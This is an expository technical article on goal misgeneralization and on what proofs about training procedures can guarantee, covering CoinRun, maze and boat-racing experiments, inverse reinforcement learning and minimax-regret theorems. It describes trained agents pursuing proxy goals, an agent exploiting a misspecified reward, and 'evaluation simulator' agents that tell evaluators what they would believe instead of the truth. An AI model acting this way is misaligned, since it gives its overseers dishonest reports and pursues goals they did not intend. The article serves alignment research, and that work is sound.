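# Guarantees against goal misgeneralization: what training procedures can and cannot be proved to do

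## Goal misgeneralization and what a guarantee must state

Goal misgeneralization is a failure of machine learning in which a trained system stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal that its designers did not intend. Typically, the intended and unintended goals required much the same behaviour during training, so training did little to expose the difference. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations, using simple video games. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) coined the term and added cases from other kinds of system.

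Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list goal misgeneralization among the ways an AI system can come to act against its developers' intentions, and define it as drawing "incorrect general lessons" from training data. They wrote their report, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with guidance from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. They call alignment in general an open scientific problem. They include more varied training environments among potentially promising directions, but do not present any of these as a solution.

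A developer or regulator may want a proof that a given training procedure will not cause goal misgeneralization. Such a proof needs exact terms, most of which come from reinforcement learning.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act and scoring the results. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) sets out the standard picture, in which an agent interacts with an environment. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as the image on a game screen, and chooses an action using a rule called its policy. The environment then changes, and a reward function written by the designers assigns a number, the reward, to what happened. An episode is one run from a starting position to an end.

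The return is the total reward of an episode, usually with later rewards discounted. If the rewards at successive steps are r₀, r₁, r₂, …, the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. In Murphy's example, γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 adds 0.86 to the return if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. Reaching the goal sooner therefore gives a higher return. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, which is the average over any randomness in the game or the agent's choices. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return.

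In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) define a policy's expected regret as the best policy's expected return minus the policy's own. If the best policy averages 8 and the trained one averages 5, the regret is 3. Subtracting accounts for differences in difficulty between situations, since a return of 5 is excellent if nothing better is possible but poor if 10 is achievable.

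Many games generate their layouts with a program, and each layout is a level. The training distribution sets which levels the agent trains on and how often. The deployment distribution does the same for the levels it encounters in deployment, and any difference between the two is a distribution shift. Reward shapes the policy during training. Once the policy stops learning, it keeps choosing actions in deployment whether or not any reward follows.

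### The CoinRun experiment

CoinRun is a platform game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues gave a reward of 10 for the coin and zero for everything else, and touching the coin ended the episode. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The researchers used a standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization, to train a neural network for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels. The network received only the pixels of the screen.

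The agent learned to reach the end of the level reliably. When the researchers then put the coin at a random reachable place, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end, dodging obstacles on the way. Its skill carried over to the new levels, but it used that skill to pursue a proxy goal, "move right", which had matched the true goal, "get the coin", in every training level.

An agent that runs through a level will sometimes hit a coin by accident. To account for this, Langosco and colleagues calculated how often a policy that ignores the coin would collect it. Their agent collected the coin more often than that, so the coin may still have influenced the agent, but the influence cannot have been strong. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and a network with memory, averaging over ten training runs, and their agent earned nearly the same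 reward when they made the coin invisible.

Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents, varying the share of training levels in which the coin was placed at random. A share of just 2 percent (about 2,000 of 100,000 levels) greatly improved the agents' pursuit of the coin, and larger shares improved it further. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, scattering coins over the last fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. The original 100,000 levels all differed in terrain and enemies, but that variety had not helped because none of the levels rewarded pursuing the coin over reaching the end of the level.

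The 2 percent figure may not hold for other tasks. In a maze game from the same paper, a mouse trained with cheese always in the upper right corner later went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues then varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training. The mouse kept relying on location until that region was quite large. The paper gives no way to predict how much variety a new task will need.

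Goal misgeneralization also occurs outside games and reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues in which the task was to evaluate expressions such as x + y − 3 after asking the user for the unknown values. All ten had exactly two unknowns. The model still behaved correctly with one or three unknowns. But when given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" before giving the answer. The prompt had instructed it to give the value once all the variables were known, but the ten samples were equally consistent with a rule of asking at least one question before answering.

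### Lost competence, wrong reward, wrong goal

Poor results in a new situation do not by themselves show that an agent has learned a wrong goal. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that failed in two different ways. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in a set order in a three-dimensional world full of obstacles, and it could pick up the order by following an expert partner. In one case, the researchers flipped its view of the world vertically, and the agent lost its competence and got stuck near the top of the map.

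When the researchers left the agent's view unchanged but replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent steered through the obstacles as well as before, but it followed its partner closely and repeatedly incurred penalties. This was goal misgeneralization. The reward had been correct all along, because the agent had earned points for visiting the right sphere and never for following anyone. The agent also did worse than an incompetent one would have. Standing still or moving at random would usually have scored 0 or 1, whereas following the anti-expert scored well below zero.

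A wrongly specified reward produces a different failure. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course and none for progress around it. The researchers had assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. Instead, the agent circled indefinitely in a lagoon, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire and rammed other boats, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

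Langosco and colleagues suggest telling a bad reward from a badly learned goal by scoring the behaviour with the reward used in training. The boat circling in its lagoon scores very well, while the agent that runs past the coin scores badly. This distinction limits what a proof about training can achieve. A theorem that the agent will earn nearly the highest possible reward in every new level would rule out the CoinRun failure but would not stop the boat from circling.

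### Why an agent's goal is an inference

Saying that the CoinRun agent "has the goal" of moving right summarises what it does. Both founding papers define goals through behaviour, though in different ways.

Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions that a policy produces. In the first, an agent produced the trajectory while pursuing some reward function. In the second, a "device" produced it by following a fixed rule from observations to actions, without pursuing any goal. Each explanation needs a prior, which assigns starting probabilities to the possible reward functions or rules. Under the agent explanation, the probability of a trajectory τ is the sum, over all reward functions R, of the probability of τ given R times the prior probability of R. The device explanation uses the same sum with rules in place of reward functions.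 A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little of the true reward in the new environment and its trajectories are, on average, more probable under the agent explanation than under the device explanation.

They tested the definition on scripted paths through a small grid. Paths that led competently to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent, while paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route had a probability of 0.07. The definition does not scale well because a useful prior over goals is hard to write down and the sums soon become too large to compute. For CoinRun, they instead proposed a plausible goal and tested it against a rival.

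Shah and colleagues avoid priors and do not require reinforcement learning. They provisionally define a system as capable of a task if a little further tuning would make it do the task well. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if an observer can view that behaviour, without any tuning, as doing the corresponding task well. Goal misgeneralization then means that in the new situation the system is capable of the intended task, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. They say that the system need not represent a goal internally or desire to pursue one. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives a stricter, causal definition that requires optimal behaviour under both goals, each in its own set of situations.

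Under definitions of this kind, several goals can fit the same behaviour. "Move right" explains what the CoinRun agent did, but so does "go to the wall". To test which fit better, Langosco and colleagues built levels whose end wall the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, which favours "move right". Yet the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, so one trained system contained two different proxies. In the official account, Bengio and colleagues write that the agent went to the coin's original location, which fits the ordinary test levels but not the ones with the permeable wall.

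The same difficulty arises in inferring people's preferences from their choices. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learns a customer's taste in flights from two past bookings, both expensive, nonstop night flights. The customer may dislike cost and night travel but dislike stops even more, or she may enjoy expensive night flights. Both explanations fit the bookings, so the next flight the assistant picks could be the one she would like least.

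### Bounding regret without naming the goal

A theorem can be useful without settling any of this, because regret is calculated from the policy, the true reward function and the levels, without reference to the agent's own goal. If regret in deployment is proved to be close to zero, the agent cannot be running past many coins, however its aims are best described. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a result of this type, which bounds how far the policy's return on the true goal in deployment can fall below the best possible return. The bound rules out incompetence as well as goal misgeneralization, because both cause regret.

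A proof that covers only certain levels does not establish how an agent behaves on others. If every coin in the covered levels is at the right-hand end, an agent that seeks coins and an agent that runs right can both have zero regret, so the proof holds for both.

An agent with small regret may also do harm. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that comparing an agent with the best policy cannot distinguish a merely imperfect outcome from a damaging one. They propose comparing it with a baseline value, the return if nobody had deployed the agent. Suppose the best possible return is 10 and the agent obtains 8. Its regret is 2 whatever the baseline, but deployment helped if the baseline was 5 and did damage if it was 9. Anyone who accepts a regret bound as a safety claim should therefore ask what a shortfall of that size could consist of.

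### Five things to specify

A guarantee against goal misgeneralization must state five things. The table lists them for CoinRun. The last row is an example of a claim one might want, which no one has proved for the CoinRun agent.

| To be stated | What it fixes | CoinRun |
|---|---|---|
| Situations covered | The levels to which the conclusion applies | All levels the game's generator can build, with the coin at any reachable place |
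| Shift allowed | How deployment may differ from training | Coin at the right-hand end in all training levels, or in all but 2 percent; coin at random in deployment |
| Feedback available | What the learner can find out about the true goal, and where | A reward of 10 for touching the coin, during training only |
| Quality of optimisation | How near the learner comes to the best score on its training objective | 200 million steps of a standard algorithm, with no proved bound on the remaining gap |
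| Conclusion and probability | The quantity bounded, and how often the bound may fail | Expected regret of at most a tenth of the highest return, in 99 of 100 training runs |

A guarantee must cover only situations in which the true goal has a definite meaning. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time. Whether that was an error depends on whether the designers cared about shape or colour, and the training reward did not distinguish between them. Regret is undefined for such a level until someone specifies which one matters.

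A guarantee must state its assumptions about feedback and distribution shift together. When the coin is always at the end of the training levels, running right and seeking the coin receive the same reward, and longer or better training cannot change that. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore assume that the designers can train the agent in distinguishing levels, where some policy that is best for the proxy goal does badly on the true goal, and that the reward is reliable in those levels. CoinRun easily meets both conditions because the designers can put the coin anywhere and the game registers every touch. A task in which people must judge rare and unfamiliar cases may meet neither condition.

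Theorems often take the quality of optimisation as given, so it is easy to overlook. Suppose 2 percent of training levels have a displaced coin. An agent that ignores the coin but is otherwise perfect loses at most 2 percent of the highest possible return, averaged over training. A guarantee that training comes within 2 percent of the best average return therefore does not exclude that agent. The trained agents did better than such a guarantee requires, which must be due to how the algorithm and the network learn.

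The conclusion must state what it averages over. With returns scaled to run from 0 to 1, an expected regret of 0.1 may mean a small loss in every level or complete failure in one level out of ten. If the conclusion includes a probability, it must also specify what is random: the draw of the training levels, the starting state of the network, or the levels met in deployment. The theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues has no probability in its conclusion, since it covers every policy that comes close enough to the best value of the training objective. But it remains uncertain whether a particular training run came that close. Repeating the run gives only weak evidence. Even if ten independent runs out of ten produced an agent that seeks the coin, the procedure could still fail up to 26 percent of the time, at the 95 percent confidence level.

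## Whether training can tell the goal from a proxy

Anyone seeking a guarantee should first check whether the training situations and the feedback available in them rule out harmful proxy goals. CoinRun's original training levels did not, because running right earned as much reward as seeking the coin. Friedl and colleagues state this observation as a lemma, and its assumptions show what a designer has to add to obtain a guarantee.

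### Causal influence diagrams

Friedl and colleagues state the lemma using causal influence diagrams, which represent a decision problem as a network of variables joined by arrows. Chance variables describe the environment, decision variables describe the agent's choices, and utility variables hold the score that training tries to raise. An arrow from a variable into a decision means the agent observes that variable before choosing. Any other arrow means the first variable directly affects the second. Each chance variable has a rule that gives its probabilities based on the variables that point to it. The agent's policy supplies the rule for the decision, and together, these rules determine the expected utility.

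A distribution shift is then an intervention that replaces the rule for one or more variables and leaves the other rules alone. In one of the paper's examples, an AI answers questions about the weather from a report of temperature, rainfall and wind. If the temperatures in training have a mean of 10°C and a standard deviation of 5°C, those in reports from a hotter country might have a mean of 20°C and a standard deviation of 4°C. The arrows determine which other variables change as a result.

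Friedl and colleagues define an agent as a map that assigns a policy to every such shift. The agent is robustly capable on a set of shifts if its policy is optimal under each of them. This definition is idealised because it lets the policy depend directly on the shift, whereas a network playing a game receives only the screen as input.

### A proxy that training cannot exclude

A mouse starts in the middle of a corridor of five squares. The cheese is always at the right-hand end in training and always at the left-hand end after the shift. The mouse moves one square at a time, and the episode ends when it reaches either end. The true reward is 1 for reaching the cheese, and the proxy reward is 1 for reaching the right-hand end. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward on the second move adds 0.9 to the return. The table compares three mice.

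| What the mouse does | True return in training | Proxy return in training | True return after the shift | Proxy return after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walks to the cheese | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Walks to the right-hand end | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Walks right if the cheese is there, otherwise paces in the middle | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Friedl and colleagues call a training environment ambiguous between two utility functions if, under every training distribution, exactly the same policies are optimal for both. The training corridor is ambiguous because walking straight to the right is the only optimal policy under each reward.

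A proxy substantially diverges from the true goal if, under some shift, every optimal policy for the proxy is very suboptimal for the true goal. Moving the cheese to the left is such a shift, since every optimal policy for the proxy then earns a true reward of 0 when 0.9 was possible. The definition sets no threshold for "very suboptimal", so anyone applying it to a real system has to choose one.

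By their definition, an agent misgeneralizes its goal if it is optimal for the true goal on all the training distributions, but on some new distributions it is optimal for the proxy and very suboptimal for the true goal. The second mouse meets this definition, but the third does not, because it is competent at neither goal after the shift.

Lemma 1 applies to a training procedure that may output any agent that is robustly capable on the training distributions. By the lemma, the procedure may output an agent that misgeneralizes its goal if training is ambiguous between the true goal and a substantially divergent proxy.

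The proof starts from an agent that is optimal for the proxy under every shift. On each training distribution, the policies that are optimal for the proxy are also optimal for the true goal. The agent is therefore optimal for the true goal throughout training, and the procedure may output it. But because the proxy substantially diverges from the true goal, this agent does very badly on the true goal under some shift, which must lie outside training. The agent is still optimal for the proxy under that shift, so its failure is goal misgeneralization rather than lost competence.

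The proof uses only half of the definition of ambiguity, that every policy optimal for the proxy in training is also optimal for the true goal. Suppose the designers do not care how long the mouse takes. Pacing about before walking right is then optimal for the true goal but not for the discounted proxy, so the training corridor is no longer ambiguous as defined. The second mouse is still optimal for both goals in training, and it still fails after the shift. Designers therefore can't rule out a harmful proxy just by showing that the two goals have different sets of optimal policies in training.

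### When an evaluator supplies the reward

Friedl and colleagues apply the lemma to eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of training an AI to report honestly on things its trainers cannot observe. LessWrong's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* illustrates the problem with a model that predicts what cameras will show. A plan that involves tampering with the cameras can look good on screen, and the model may contain information about the tampering that no camera shows.

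An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the most probable answer according to the agent's own model of the world. For example, a football referee who trusts linesmen with 99 percent accuracy will sometimes be honest but wrong. Friedl and colleagues prove that honesty and truthfulness coincide for a sufficiently capable agent whose observations determine the answer. Trainers who could always check the truth could therefore encourage honesty by rewarding correct answers.

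Usually, though, the reward comes from an evaluator, who gives 1 if the answer matches the evaluator's best guess and 0 otherwise. In one of the paper's examples, a human engineer grades an AI that labels pieces of code as correct or faulty. The undesirable outcome is an "evaluation simulator", an agent that gives whatever answer the evaluator would believe.

Theorem 5.1 covers an evaluator who makes learnable mistakes in training. A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent observes, the evaluator's most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth. Suppose an engineer is evaluating a piece of code that is faulty with probability 0.9. The engineer misses the likely bug 80 percent of the time and never rejects good code, so the probability of approval is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82. Answering "correct" therefore earns 0.82 on average, while the honest answer, "faulty", earns 0.18.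 Every optimal agent gives the engineer's most probable verdict.

Random errors don't necessarily have this effect. If the engineer instead misjudged 20 percent of all code at random, "faulty" would earn 0.74, and honesty would earn more reward than dishonesty.

The theorem also concludes that the agent is dishonest, which requires the true answer to be more likely under the agent's own model. For this step, Friedl and colleagues rely on a result from *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), which assumes near-optimal behaviour under far more distributional shifts than training normally includes. An agent that is optimal only in training might copy the engineer's mistakes without having a more accurate model of the code.

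Theorem 5.2 assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but does make some elsewhere. For example, the engineer might judge all the training code correctly but miss subtle bugs in code that someone wrote to deceive. The goals "give the true label" and "give the engineer's label" then earn the same reward throughout training, but lead to different labels where the engineer misses a bug. A procedure is indifferent between robustly capable agents if, for all the developers know, it could output any of them. By Lemma 1, such a procedure may output the evaluation simulator, the agent that gives the engineer's label.

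More feedback of the same kind would not help. If the engineer kept marking in deployment, the simulator would get full marks on the deceptive code and the honest agent would lose marks. Adding that code to the training set, with the same engineer marking it, could make the problem worse. If the engineer's mistakes on it were learnable, then by Theorem 5.1 every optimal agent would be a simulator.

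These theorems cover only questions about the values of variables, and they assume that the agent and its developers use the same set of variables. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that a very advanced AI might have no variable that corresponds to the question.

### Many rewards for one behaviour

The ambiguity in Lemma 1 is closely related to an older problem in inverse reinforcement learning, the task of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) described the set of all reward functions that make a given policy optimal and identified the size of this set as a key difficulty.

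Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the theorem for rewards that depend only on the agent's state. Let R list the reward for each state, and let P_π and P_a be tables of the probabilities of moving between states under policy π and under action a. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0,

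where I is the identity matrix and γ the discount factor. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the expected return from each state under the policy. The inequality requires that deviating for a single step, then going back to the policy, never raises the expected return. Many reward functions usually satisfy it, and a reward of zero everywhere always does, since every policy is then optimal.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) for four states produce the same optimal behaviour as (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) in every environment Amin and Singh consider, because the second list is the first shifted and rescaled. Shifting is harmless only because their agents never stop. In the five-square corridor, where the episode ends when the agent reaches either end, adding a reward of 1 per move would make pacing forever worth 10 and walking to the cheese worth 2.8.

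Other ambiguity matters as soon as the environment changes. In one of Amin and Singh's mazes, an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, has a smaller reward that doesn't affect the agent's path in this maze. An experimenter can find out by moving the walls. Suppose x is now 11 steps away and y only 4, and the agent goes to y and stays there. If the discount factor is 0.8 and no other square has a reward, y must be worth at least 0.8⁷, or about 0.21, times as much as x.

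Any source of data leaves some set of reward functions open. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) count this ambiguity as harmless for a particular use if every function in the set gives the same result in that use. They prove that observing an optimal policy that gives every optimal action some probability narrows the set to reward functions with the same optimal policies in that environment. Any of these functions is enough to choose an optimal policy there, which is why a proxy can work perfectly until the environment changes.

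Skalse and colleagues also show that a learned reward can transfer badly to an environment with different dynamics. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, and its reward depends on which state follows. Rewards of 1 and 1 average 1, but so do rewards of −9 and 11. Optimal behaviour depends only on the average, so it cannot distinguish the two pairs. If the action instead leads to the first state 90 percent of the time, the averages become 1 and −7. Other pairs that average 1 under equal probabilities could have any average under the new ones. Skalse and colleagues conclude that, where the dynamics differ, the learned reward may be essentially unconstrained. Their result requires rewards that can depend on the next state, and it does not establish that a learner would choose a bad pair.

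Observing behaviour in more than one environment can remove much of the ambiguity. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) study agents that receive a bonus for acting somewhat randomly, so that their action probabilities show how strongly they prefer one action to another. With 100 states and 4 actions, the policy supplies only 300 independent numbers to determine 400 unknown rewards, which leaves 100 free. Cao and colleagues prove that a second environment with the same reward, but sufficiently different dynamics or discounting, fixes the reward up to an added constant. If the environments are only barely different enough, small errors in estimating the policies can cause large errors in the reward.

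### Capability does not settle the goal

Richens and Everitt prove that an agent with low regret under a large enough set of shifts must have learned an approximately correct causal model of its environment. This is weaker than a guarantee that such an agent has learned the right goal.

Their proof recovers the model from the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent guesses whether a hidden variable is 0 or 1 and earns 1 for being right. The variable is 1 with probability 0.7, but an experimenter sets it to 0 in a fraction q of cases. The probability of a 1 is then 0.7(1 − q), which falls to 1/2 when q reaches 2/7, so an optimal agent switches its guess from 1 to 0 at that point. An observer who sees the switch at 2/7 can calculate the original 0.7. Richens and Everitt extend this method to recover the arrows and probabilities for all the variables that affect the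 utility. If the agent's regret is small rather than zero, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the regret.

The theorem assumes that the agent's decision does not affect its score through the environment, which excludes most games. It also assumes that the shifts can change which policy is optimal. The corridor fails this second condition because a mouse that can see the cheese does best by walking to it, wherever it is.

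Finally, the observer must know the agent's utility function. If the agent valued a correct guess of 1 twice as much as a correct guess of 0, the same switch at 2/7 would imply an original probability of 7/15 instead of 0.7.

Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that a causal model is enough to find an optimal policy for any given utility function over the model's variables. Two agents could therefore have the same accurate model of a maze and use it to pursue different goals.

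In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result for agents that can carry out long sequences of subgoals in an environment they fully observe. The longer the sequences an agent can reliably complete, the more accurately its policy encodes the environment's transition probabilities. If an optimal agent can handle sequences of 101 subgoals, an observer can recover a transition probability of 0.5 to within about 0.07. Richens, Abel and colleagues compare this with inverse reinforcement learning. An observer needs the optimal policies for several goals to determine the environment fully, just as an observer needs the optimal policies in several environments to determine the reward fully. Their method takes the agent's goals as given, so it does not show which goal an agent has learned.

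### How much the lemma shows

Lemma 1 proves that goal misgeneralization is possible, but does not show how likely it is. It also relies on a very strong assumption, that the training procedure may output any agent that is optimal in training. One such agent is the third mouse, which paces when the cheese is on the left. The assumption therefore rules out any guarantee that the agent will be competent in new situations, let alone that it will pursue the right goal. Real training is more selective. The CoinRun agent, for instance, could still dodge obstacles when the coin moved.

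The lemma is most useful for judging proposed guarantees. A proof that relies only on optimal behaviour in ambiguous training situations must contain an error. A sound proof needs training situations that distinguish the goal from the proxy, a learner that is not indifferent between them, or evidence other than behaviour.

A single proxy can be easy to rule out. One training corridor with the cheese on the left is enough to exclude a mouse that always goes right. But a mouse trained in corridors with cheese on both sides might still be seeking anything yellow, and ruling out that proxy would take another kind of maze.

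Amin and Singh show that an experimenter who can set any transition probabilities can identify an optimal agent's reward for d states, up to shifting and rescaling and to within an error of ε. This takes a number of environments proportional to log(d/ε). The experimenter first has the agent choose between pairs of states to find the best and worst ones. The experimenter then offers the agent a choice between each remaining state and a gamble on those two, and adjusts the odds to find where the agent is indifferent.

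Designers rarely have that much control. In simulations on a 10-by-10 grid with rewards of up to 10, Amin and Singh could change only the walls. With a single maze, the estimated reward of at least one square was off by more than 5, even in the best of their settings.

Whether training can tell the goal from a proxy also depends on how close to optimal the trained agent is. If the coin is displaced in 2 percent of CoinRun's training levels, an agent that ignores the coin is suboptimal, so Lemma 1 no longer applies to it. But a guarantee of near-optimal average return still does not exclude that agent. One response is to train for minimax expected regret, which focuses training on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of optimal.

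A learner that is not indifferent could also avoid the lemma's conclusion. Friedl and colleagues mention a procedure that keeps training until the agent passes a capability threshold, and so favours agents that pass. But the second mouse is capable in training, so it would pass too. Excluding it requires an inductive bias that favours the true goal over the proxy when both fit the training equally well. In the original CoinRun experiment the bias favoured the proxy, so a designer cannot assume that it will help.

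Evidence other than behaviour might separate two agents that act identically throughout training. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods, which examine a network's internal workings, to provide feedback during training. Their impossibility result covers only strategies that depend on the agent's behaviour, but the reasoning behind Lemma 1 applies to any added check. If some misgeneralizing agent would pass both the behavioural training and the internal check, a procedure that does not favour some passing agents over others may still output it. A guarantee based on interpretability would therefore need its own proof that no such agent can pass.

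## Average return or worst-case regret

An agent that pursues the proxy can get a nearly optimal average return if levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal are rare in training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study how much an almost optimal agent can get wrong under two training objectives. The first, used in standard reinforcement learning, is to maximise average return over a fixed distribution of levels. The second is minimax expected regret.

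### A shift towards distinguishing levels

In this model, an environment has finitely many levels, states and actions. The level determines where an episode can start and what each action does. The policy observes both the level and the current state. Returns range from 0 to 1.

The paper's simplest example is a mouse in a maze. The true goal is to reach the cheese, and the proxy goal is to reach the top-left corner. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. A maze with the cheese in the top-left corner is non-distinguishing, since the shortest path to the corner is also the shortest path to the cheese. A level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy gets a true return more than C below the best possible. Most mazes with the cheese elsewhere are C-distinguishing.

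The words "at least one" matter when no policy can earn any proxy reward, for example because walls cut the corner off completely. All policies are then equally optimal for the proxy, including one that fetches the cheese and one that stands still. The level counts as distinguishing because of the policy that stands still. A level where pursuing the proxy loses some true reward, but never more than C, belongs to neither class.

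In the model, distribution shift raises the share of C-distinguishing levels from α in training to β in deployment. The remaining levels are non-distinguishing. The worrying case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

### Why a nearly optimal average is not enough

Let ε be the optimisation error, the amount by which a policy's average training return may fall below the best possible. By Theorem 1, if α is at most ε, some policy within ε of the best average training return is optimal for the proxy in deployment and falls more than βC short of the best true return there.

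The proof builds such a policy. In each C-distinguishing level, the policy copies one that is optimal for the proxy and loses more than C on the true goal. In every other level, it copies any proxy-optimal policy. A single policy can do this because it observes which level it is in.

In training, this policy loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels, by definition, and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, because returns run from 0 to 1. Its average loss is therefore at most α, which is within the permitted ε. In deployment, it loses more than C in a share β of the levels, so its average loss exceeds βC.

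Suppose α is 0.005, ε is 0.01, β is 0.9 and C is 0.8. The policy loses at most 0.005 on average in training, half the permitted error, but more than 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 in deployment. If training contains no distinguishing levels, α is 0 and the theorem applies even when ε is 0, so perfect optimisation does not prevent large losses in deployment, as in the ambiguous training environments of Lemma 1.

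Like that lemma, Theorem 1 shows only that a bad outcome is possible, and does not model the learner's inductive bias.

### The guarantee from minimax expected regret

Minimax expected regret selects the policy with the smallest worst-case expected regret, where an adversary responds to each policy with the mixture of levels that maximizes that policy's expected regret. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) credit the rule to Leonard Savage's work on decisions under uncertainty. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, they turned it into a method of unsupervised environment design, in which an automatic adversary keeps proposing levels for the agent to train on.

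A mixture of levels cannot have a higher expected regret than the worst level in it, so the adversary can do just as well by choosing a single level. A policy's worst-case regret is therefore its highest expected regret in any level.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove (Theorem 2) that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the smallest achievable, its expected true return in deployment is within ε of the best possible, whatever mixture of levels it encounters.

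To prove this, let m be the smallest achievable worst-case regret. The policy's worst-case regret is at most m + ε. The adversary could have chosen the deployment mixture, so the policy's regret in deployment is also at most m + ε.

It remains to show that m is zero. A policy that checks which level it is in and then follows an optimal policy for that level has no regret in any level. Therefore m is zero, and the deployment regret is at most ε.

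This last step works only if the policy observes the level. The published proof of Theorem 2 uses a weaker fact, that for every mixture some policy has zero regret. That fact alone would allow a different policy for each mixture. The combined policy, which the paper constructs in an appendix, is a single policy with zero regret for every mixture.

The proof does not use the proxy goal or α, β and C, so the same bound covers every proxy and designers need not know which ones to guard against. With ε at 0.01, the regret in deployment is at most 0.01, compared with more than 0.72 for the policy in the earlier example. Even a training run that only gets within 0.5 of the smallest worst-case regret cannot have produced that policy, because it loses more than 0.8 in some levels.

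The bound also holds in each level separately, so it rules out complete failure in one level out of a hundred, which a small average regret would allow. But when outcomes within a level depend on chance, an expected regret of 0.01 still allows a mouse to lose everything in one episode out of a hundred. One way to choose ε is to use Marklund and colleagues' baseline value, which is the return if nobody deploys the agent. A regret bound ensures that deployment does no harm on average only if the bound is smaller than the gap between the best possible return and that baseline.

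Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that, conversely, a policy within ε of the best return under every mixture of levels has worst-case regret of at most ε, so it approximately solves the minimax problem. Some other training method might find such a policy, but a proof that the method protects against every shift within the level space would also prove that the method achieves low worst-case regret.

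### When the policy cannot see the level

Many agents see only part of their surroundings and so may be unable to carry out the combined policy. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent. The goal is in the left arm of the first maze and the right arm of the second. Reaching it earns 1 and choosing the wrong arm earns −1. An agent that always turns left has a regret of 0 in the first maze and 2 in the second. Guessing at random gives an average return of 0 and a regret of 1 in both, and no policy has a lower worst-case regret.

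Suppose the level space also contains ordinary mazes, which the agent can recognise and where reaching the goal earns 0.9. An agent that guesses in the T-mazes and fails in every ordinary maze has a regret of at most 0.9 in the ordinary ones, so its worst-case regret is still 1 and it counts as a minimax regret policy. An adversary that looks for the highest regret would keep returning to the T-mazes, where the agent has nothing left to learn. Beukman and colleagues call this "regret stagnation".

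Abdel Sadek and colleagues add a term g to their theorem's bound, so that the policy's deployment return is within ε + g of the best return any policy with the same observations could achieve. The term g is the smallest achievable worst-case regret minus the smallest achievable regret on the deployment mixture. If deployment is split equally between the two T-mazes, g is 1 − 1 = 0 and the original bound still holds. If deployment consists of ordinary mazes, g is 1 − 0 = 1, and the bound guarantees nothing because it allows a loss of more than 1 when the agent could earn at most 0.9.

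Beukman and colleagues propose solving the problem in rounds. After finding a minimax regret policy, they fix its behaviour for every history of observations and actions that can arise in the levels the adversary chose. They then minimise the worst-case regret over the remaining levels, and repeat. They prove that each round preserves the policy's overall worst-case regret and never increases its worst-case regret on the remaining levels. In the example, a later round would cover the ordinary mazes, where the agent can reduce its regret to zero.

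Under this repair, when a remaining level at first looks like an earlier one, the agent must act as it did before, even if another action would be better in the new level. A complete solution also requires the adversaries to choose every level at least once over all the rounds, which Beukman and colleagues consider infeasible in practice.

### When the adversary is imperfect

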